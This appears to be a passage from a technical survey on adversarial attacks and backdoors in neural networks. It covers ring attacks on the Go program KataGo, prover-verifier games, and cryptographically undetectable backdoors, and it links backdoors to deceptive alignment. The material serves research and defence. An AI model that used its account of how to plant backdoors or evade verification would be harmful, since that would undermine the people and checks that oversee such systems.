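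### Heuristic attacks compared with exact answers

On small networks, an exact solver can show how close a search comes to finding the nearest misclassified point. Marro and Lombardi, whose theorems about attack and defence appear in the fourth section, trained 18 image classifiers with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. They used three architectures for handwritten digits and three for CIFAR-10 photographs, and trained each in three ways. On about 2,250 images per dataset, they ran seven search methods and kept the closest misclassified point found by any of them. A mixed-integer solver then computed the true smallest distance to such a point in the max norm. The resulting dataset is called UG100.

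A search can only overestimate this distance. If the true distance is 0.050 and the search finds 0.052, a tester who tests a radius of 0.051 will wrongly conclude that the network is robust at that radius. The table shows the average overestimates.

| Search method | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| All seven methods together | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| Projected gradient descent | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
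| Brendel & Bethge | 18.5% | 508.7% |
| Single gradient step | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |

A method that works well on one dataset can fail badly on another, so the combination is much more reliable than any single method. With faster settings, the combination was about as accurate and took eight hours on one desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours.

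Results for individual networks can differ from the averages. For one adversarially trained digit classifier, the overestimate was 8.8%, and the search came within one grey level of the true distance on fewer than half of the images.

Because the errors were fairly regular, Marro and Lombardi could correct for them. They fitted a linear formula that turns the distance the search found into a cautious estimate of the true distance, set so that the true distance would be smaller than this estimate for only 1% of images. On images left out of the fitting, the actual rate was close to 1% for almost every network, though it averaged 4.1% for one. This gives a useful statistical estimate for similar networks and images, but it does not prove that any particular image is safe.

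The comparison leaves out the images for which the solver could not find the exact distance. These were 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs on average, and 44% for one network. We therefore don't know how well the searches did on the problems hardest to solve exactly. Also, no one had built these networks to mislead a search, as someone planting a backdoor might.

### Opponents as attacks

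In a game, an attack is an opponent's policy. In 2019, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such adversarial policies against simulated humanoids that had learned to compete through self-play, or playing against copies of themselves. *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversaries won with less than 3% of the training steps used for self-play. They behaved so oddly that a person could recognise the attack from still images.

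Retraining a victim against one adversary helped against that adversary but could make the victim weaker against others. Similarly, a rock-paper-scissors player who always chooses rock can learn to beat paper by always choosing scissors, but then loses to rock.

Liu and colleagues show that common forms of adversarial training may never converge to a stable policy. They propose training the attacker and the victim at different speeds, and prove that their method converges to the most robust policy in their setting.

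They also prove a bound that holds for every adversarial policy, provided the attacker controls the other player only part of the time. Let ε be the probability of control at each step, let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous one's. The attack then lowers the victim's total expected reward by at most

2ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, the total reward is at most 100 and the bound is 20,000ε. The bound is therefore informative only if ε is below 0.005, which means the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200 on average.

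### Go programs trained to resist known attacks

The simulated humanoids were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Tony Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo misjudges the danger to ring-shaped groups of stones, so their adversary leads it to form one and then captures the group. The adversary can win even when KataGo uses ten million visits, or search steps, per move. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer.

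Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers had added positions from the attack to its training since December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its self-play games started from such positions, and later a few tenths of a percent.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained a new adversary against the improved program. In each round, 18% of the program's training games were against the adversary.
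- They also built a program around a vision transformer, because KataGo's convolutional network processes the board in small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large groups.

They then trained new adversaries against the finished programs. An adversary could query the program's network but not read its weights. The table includes the undefended program for comparison. The 27% in the table comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

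| Program | Adversary | Program's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New kind of attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
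| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended versions of KataGo would have looked safe if tested only with known attacks. The version that the developers trained further never lost to the original adversary, and the version trained over nine rounds lost only a few percent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. Most of the new attacks were variations on the original ring, and human players would find them no harder to answer.

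Failed searches for an attack also made programs seem more robust than they were. In rounds five, six and eight, the new adversary did poorly against the program it was meant to beat, but the ninth adversary later beat all three programs, even when they searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues conclude that training had got stuck in those rounds. The separately trained adversary similarly won only 4% of games against a program at 4,096 visits, although the ninth adversary won 42% against the same program at 65,536 visits.

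The weakness also appears in a transformer, so convolution cannot be its only cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely explanation, because a program trained only against copies of itself may never reach the positions in which it goes wrong.

### A loss bound against every opponent

In small games, we can compute the worst case instead of searching for it. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, study agents for simplified poker and a dice game. An equilibrium strategy guarantees the best possible average result against a perfect opponent, but it wins less than it could against a weak one. Their agent departs from equilibrium to exploit an opponent's mistakes, and limits how much a stronger opponent could gain from this.

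The limit applies to the strategy's exploitability, the extra amount per hand that the best possible opponent could win on average. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, for a stake of 1. An opponent who always plays paper wins 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average. Always playing rock wins 0, and always playing scissors loses 0.25. Mixing the moves earns a weighted average of these three numbers, so the three calculations are enough to show that no opponent can win more than 0.25 per round on average, even one who knows the player's strategy.

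The same idea works for a game with many moves. Once the agent's strategy is fixed, a program can work backwards through the game tree and find the opponent's best choice in each situation. Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, has only 288 decision situations, and the calculation takes about three milliseconds. The agent plays a new strategy only if that strategy's exploitability is within a limit, here 0.15 chips per hand. If the agent misjudges its opponent, it may win less, but the limit still holds.

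The experiments show that tests can miss a large weakness. One comparison method had no overall loss against any of 24 test opponents and gained 0.227 chips per hand over equilibrium late in the match. But the exact calculation showed that the best possible opponent could win 2.04 chips per hand from it, almost 14 times the budget of 0.150. The certified agent gained 0.209 chips per hand and never exceeded the budget.

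Li and Huang also tested an opponent that recalculated its best response whenever the agent changed strategy. The certified agent's largest expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips, while a version without the budget lost 1.79 per hand. Across three games, they checked 36,000 hands and found no loss above the bound, allowing for a numerical error of 0.005. These checks mainly test the software, since the theorem already implies the bound.

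The bound is on average losses, so an unlucky agent can still lose more on a particular hand. Computing it also requires going through the whole game tree, which is impossible for Go, with its roughly 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions. A trained opponent can replace the exact best response, but its winnings give only a lower bound on exploitability. Certifying an agent for a large game would require an upper bound, which Li and Huang leave to future work.

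### Prover-verifier games

Researchers have also used trained adversaries to make answers easier to check. In the games that Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, a network called the prover sends a message arguing that the answer to a question is "yes", whether or not this is true. A weaker network, called the verifier, receives the question and the message and tries to give the correct answer. (This verifier judges answers, unlike the verification tools in earlier sections.)

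The verifier is complete if some prover can convince it whenever the answer is "yes". It is sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is "no":

∀P ∀x ( the answer to x is "no" ⇒ the verifier rejects P's message about x )

We can replace "every prover" with "every message", as with the adversaries in the fourth section. An exact solver could therefore check soundness if the verifier is a small ReLU network and linear inequalities describe the questions whose answer is "no".

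The order in which the players choose their strategies matters, like the order of quantifiers in a formula. If the verifier commits to a strategy before it receives the question, and the prover then responds, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the verifier is complete and sound. Anil and colleagues prove this under the assumption that a complete and sound verifier is available. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send uninformative messages, because any useful information would help the verifier reject false claims.

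An equilibrium requires the verifier to withstand the best possible prover, but training tests it only against the provers the optimiser finds. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the trained verifier and attacked it again, by training the prover further and by optimising the messages directly. In one task, the networks had to recognise the colour of a plus sign in a 10 × 10 image, and the verifier could examine only part of the image. All of its "yes" answers were correct against the retrained prover, and 99% were correct against the optimised messages. None of the "yes" answers from a verifier trained with a cooperative prover were correct in either test. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that there could still be false proofs that are hard to find.

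*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the link between equilibrium and soundness no longer holds under more general assumptions about the players' strategies. This can happen when training minimizes average error. Suppose one verifier accepts each false claim with 10% probability. Another rejects every false claim except one, which a prover can always get it to accept but which comes up only once in a million questions. Training selects the second verifier because its average error is lower, although only the first limits the risk to 10% on every question.

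Hammond and Adam-Day also compare what different protocols can prove in theory. With a single message, a verifier can check problems in NP. With several rounds of messages and random questions, it can check any problem in PSPACE, as Adi Shamir proved in 1992. PSPACE includes every level of the polynomial hierarchy, so a powerful but untrusted prover could in principle convince a much weaker verifier that a network has no backdoor trigger. Shamir's protocol limits the chance of deception by any prover, but a protocol that networks learn by training does not automatically do so.

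In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues used prover-verifier games to train language models on school mathematics. According to Hammond and Adam-Day's summary, the helpful prover became more accurate during training and the verifier became harder to deceive. They also describe two studies of debate, in which two provers argue for opposite answers. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate worked better than advice from a single prover, but only slightly better than a verifier working alone. Samuel Arnesen and colleagues found that training the provers improved the verifier's accuracy in debate, but not when a single prover advised it.

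The training lowered the prover's accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that Kirchner's prover solved 60% of the test problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee avoid this loss by training one model to solve problems and another to rewrite its solutions to make them easier to check. In their experiment, the solver was correct on 57.0% of problems and the rewritten solutions were correct on 56.9%, while a prover trained in a similar way to Kirchner's reached 22.3%.

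Kim and Lee prove a theorem like the one from 2021, but their experiment provides little evidence about soundness. An adversarial model needed more training to find convincing false solutions in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was stronger, but the model still found them. Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the rewritten solutions easier to check.

### Attackers have to search too

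Testing is useful in practice because, like the random sampling in the eighth section, it works for programs far beyond what exact solvers can handle. Real attackers also have limited time and computing power, so if testers cannot find an attack, real attackers may not be able to either.

Tseng and colleagues therefore treat the computing power needed to train a successful adversary as one measure of robustness. Training the ninth adversary took 26% as much computing power as training the program it attacked, and the new kind of attack on the December 2023 program took 6%. By this measure, the defences helped somewhat. The separately trained adversary made little progress against deeper search even after about 1,400 GPU-days.

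However, these figures are for only one search method, and a better method might need much less computing power. Finding attacks to train against also takes the defender a lot of computing power. In the nine rounds of training, it took 18 times as much as learning to resist them.

Later attackers may not need to search for an attack of their own. The original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the vision transformer at 512 visits without having trained against it, and a human expert reproduced several of the new attacks by hand.

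## Can limits on the attacker's computing power replace an exact check?

Since attackers have to search, a guarantee could cover every attacker with limited computing power instead of every attack on a list. For a single fixed network, such a guarantee is no weaker than an exact one. If the network has a counterexample, a very short program can print it, and running that program takes almost no computing power. The limit matters only if the attacker's program comes first and a random process then produces the network N:

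∀ efficient A: the probability that A(N) is a successful attack on N is negligible

An algorithm is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and a probability is negligible if it eventually falls below 1/p for every polynomial p as the problem grows. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) defines a defence against attackers with limited computing power, modelled as circuits up to a given size. For every such attacker, either the classifier errs on at most a fraction 7ε of the inputs the attacker submits, where ε is the error allowed on ordinary inputs, or the defender detects the attack.

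Defenders have limited computing power too, which helps an attacker who trains the network.

### A backdoor that no efficient test finds

Suppose a bank pays a company to train a loan classifier. The bank can measure its accuracy on fresh data, but the company may have kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly and get it approved. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the company's networks from those of an honest training algorithm with more than negligible advantage. They prove two kinds of result:

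- **The tester can only run the network.** Every classifier has a backdoored version that passes all efficient tests, provided that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the two versions differ.
- **The tester sees all the weights and the training data.** Undetectable backdoors exist for two training methods that produce networks with one hidden layer and random hidden weights. For cosine units, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which also underlie modern encryption, are hard. For ReLU units, it assumes that finding a large group of mutually connected nodes hidden in a random graph is hard.

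In the second case, the malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

If the honest algorithm always produces robust networks, an exact robustness check at any one input would expose the backdoor, because every input to the planted network has a nearby input in another class. A sound polynomial-time verifier must return "unknown" for almost all honest networks. It can never return "holds" for a planted network, so if it often returned "holds" for honest ones, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor.

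### Two kinds of hardness

Wurm points out that neither this cryptographic result nor the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of trigger detection implies the other. If P ≠ NP, every efficient trigger detector fails on some networks, but those networks may be rare and contrived. The cryptographic result shows that efficient detectors fail on typical networks produced by one particular planting algorithm, but it implies nothing about the hardest networks overall. The robustness check shows that a single NP question can be enough to expose such a backdoor, so a problem can be hard on typical instances without reaching the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

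The cryptographic result also assumes that one-way functions exist, which nobody has shown to follow from P ≠ NP.

The cryptographic result is more worrying for a bank that buys a network from an untrusted company, because a malicious trainer can deliberately choose a hard instance. But the strongest version of the result applies to networks whose hidden weights stay random, whereas ordinary training adjusts them.

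### When the exact check gives the same answer for both

A test with unlimited time might still detect the 2022 backdoors. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that a class of deep networks can contain backdoors that even such a test cannot detect. The first layer of these networks compresses n whole numbers into m values with a fixed random matrix, and the later layers may not magnify or shrink differences too much. Anyone with the backdoor key can change any input to a different one with almost the same output. In a small demonstration, altering a picture of a boot changed the network's output much less than replacing it with another picture of a boot did.

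Honest and planted networks have almost the same distribution of weights. Even with unlimited computing power, a test's advantage in telling them apart is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, √(m/n) is 0.1.

Honestly trained networks also contain such pairs of inputs, because the first layer maps very many inputs into a small space. An exact solver with enough time would find a pair in either kind of network, so its answer cannot show whether someone planted a backdoor. Unlike an honest trainer, the malicious trainer knows a pair, but a formula about the network's function cannot express what someone knows.

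For the specification "no two different inputs have nearly equal outputs", limiting the attacker's computing power gives a guarantee that an exact check cannot. Even an honestly trained network violates this specification, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker can find a violation unless the trainer planted one.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the undetectable 2022 backdoor for cosine networks. People without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples at least as strong as those the key provides, so the key gives its owner no real advantage.

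### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Because these white-box attacks tamper only with random numbers, a client could supply the random numbers and demand a proof that the trainer ran the algorithm correctly. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes the trainer much more work than training alone. The proof also doesn't solve the problem if the client relies on the trainer to design the algorithm.

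Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, instead remove backdoors without looking for them, much as washing your hands removes germs you cannot see. Their method builds on an old idea for correcting faulty programs. Suppose the right answer for a whole number x from 0 to 99 is the last two digits of 7x. A model P is wrong on five of the 100 inputs, including x = 30, which an attacker chose. To find the answer for 30, we pick a random u and compute

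P(u) + P(30 − u)

keeping only the last two digits and counting modulo 100. For u = 12, the correct values are 84 and 26. They add up to 110, which gives the right answer, 10. Each of the two inputs is equally likely to be any of the 100 numbers, so each has a 5% chance of being a bad one, and the sum is right at least 90% of the time. If we repeat this with 11 random values of u and take the majority, the chance of error is at most about 0.03%. It doesn't matter which five inputs the attacker corrupted or how much computing power the attacker had.

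For tasks where the true answer is nearly a linear function of n real inputs, the method runs the model at two random points on a line through x and extrapolates to x. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the input region. The method repeats this and takes the median. It needs no labelled data, and the number of runs does not depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least about n examples. However, extrapolation magnifies the model's errors, so guaranteeing an answer within δ requires a model that is already within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For 784 inputs, that is δ/15,680.

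Similar methods work for polynomials and for some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees. The guarantee has the form

∀ task in the family ∃ clean model g ∀ sufficiently accurate N: the corrected answers are close to those of g

Since g comes before N, the attacker's choice of N cannot influence g. For the linear and polynomial tasks, the guarantee covers every input, including one the attacker picks. Randomised smoothing lacks this protection because it runs the network only near x, where an attacker can corrupt every answer.

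A client can check the accuracy condition on random samples, but usually has to assume that the task belongs to the family. Image recognition has no known structure of this kind, and the proofs also assume uniformly distributed inputs. Some restriction on tasks is unavoidable, because a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that without one, a defence that only runs the network cannot in general use fewer resources than training a new model.

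### A game with a random trigger

A defender can also try to recognise a trigger when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define when this is possible for a class of functions from n bits to one bit. Their definition is a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from the class.
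2. Chance draws the trigger x* from this distribution.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f* from the class. It must differ from f at x*, but on a random input it may differ with probability at most ε.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with x*.
5. The defender raises an alarm or stays silent. Silence wins in the first case and an alarm in the second.

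The defender sees the full description of the function it receives and can draw random inputs labelled by that function, but never sees the other function. If the attacker's f* breaks the rules, the defender automatically wins the second case. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single defender strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

For example, take the 1,024 functions on ten bits that output 1 on exactly one input, with all inputs equally likely and ε = 2/1,024. The attacker chooses f, which outputs 1 only on some input a. Unless the random trigger x* is a, f outputs 0 on x*, so f* must be the function that outputs 1 only on x*. The defender can raise an alarm whenever the output is 1. This rule is wrong only if the fresh input or the trigger is a, so the defender wins with probability 1,023/1,024, or about 99.9%.

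The defense depends on the attacker choosing f before seeing x*. Otherwise, f could be the function that outputs 1 on x*, and f* could output 1 on some other random input. Christiano and colleagues show that the attacker can then make the two cases look identical, so the defender can only guess.

If the class contains all functions on the 1,024 inputs, the defender also has to guess. The attacker can choose f at random and flip its output at x*. The result is another random function, which contains no information about x*.

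### Learning, obfuscation and decision trees

The difference between these classes is explained by their VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which a class contains every possible labelling. The VC dimension is 1 for the first class and 1,024 for the second. For a defender with unlimited time, the lowest possible chance of losing is proportional to ε times the VC dimension, up to a maximum of ½.

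The defender learns a substitute for the suspicious function. It draws about 1/(5ε) inputs labelled by that function, learns from them to predict the output on the given input, and compares the prediction with the function's actual output. A sample of this size has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f and f* differ. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote.

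If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from random examples, this defence is efficient too. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, an efficient defender for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits can do only negligibly better than guessing, even if the backdoor changes just one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour a rewritten version came from. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the class's VC dimension is only polynomial in n. ReLU networks can imitate Boolean circuits gate by gate, so the same limit on efficient defenders applies to them.

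Some defences are faster than learning, such as one for decision trees with at most 1,000 leaves on uniformly random bits, with ε = 2⁻⁵⁰. A random input reaches a leaf at depth 25 or more with probability at most 1,000 · 2⁻²⁵, or 0.003%. If the trigger reaches depth k in f and depth k* in f*, then all inputs that follow the same two paths get different outputs from the two trees. These inputs make up at least 2^−(k + k*) of all inputs, and this fraction can be at most ε, so k + k* is at least 50. If k is below 25, k* must be above 25. The defender can therefore run the tree once on the given input and raise an alarm if it reaches depth 25 or more.

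Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system learns to cooperate only when it notices signs that it is in training. They acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect, because in deceptive alignment the trigger is not drawn at random. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, but could more plausibly produce networks that are obfuscated in a looser sense.

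### Backdoors planted only through labels

The link to learning also limits attackers who can only poison training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker whose secret rule for triggers affects training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the rule, the training procedure has learned it from those examples, so poisoning cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

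Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern. When the secret key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction began to succeed together. When the key made the rule cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This limit does not apply to the 2022 white-box backdoors, because they use the random numbers in training rather than the labels. The theorem also assumes that the defender already has examples correctly labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and obtaining these may be the hardest part in practice. It covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing a backdoor.

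### What remains of "for every"

| Result | What "for every" still covers | What is restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against bounded attackers | Attackers up to a given size | Networks come from a random process |
| Undetectable backdoors, 2022 | Efficient tests | Networks from particular planting algorithms, cryptographic assumptions |
| Undetectable backdoors, 2026 | All tests, up to a small advantage | Networks with a compressing random first layer |
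| Removal without detection | Sufficiently accurate networks, however malicious | Tasks from known families, uniformly distributed inputs |
| Defendability | Input distributions, original functions and backdoored functions in the class | Random trigger, few changed inputs |
| Reconstruction after poisoning | Trigger rules that poisoning can install | Attacks through labels only, defender has labelled triggers |
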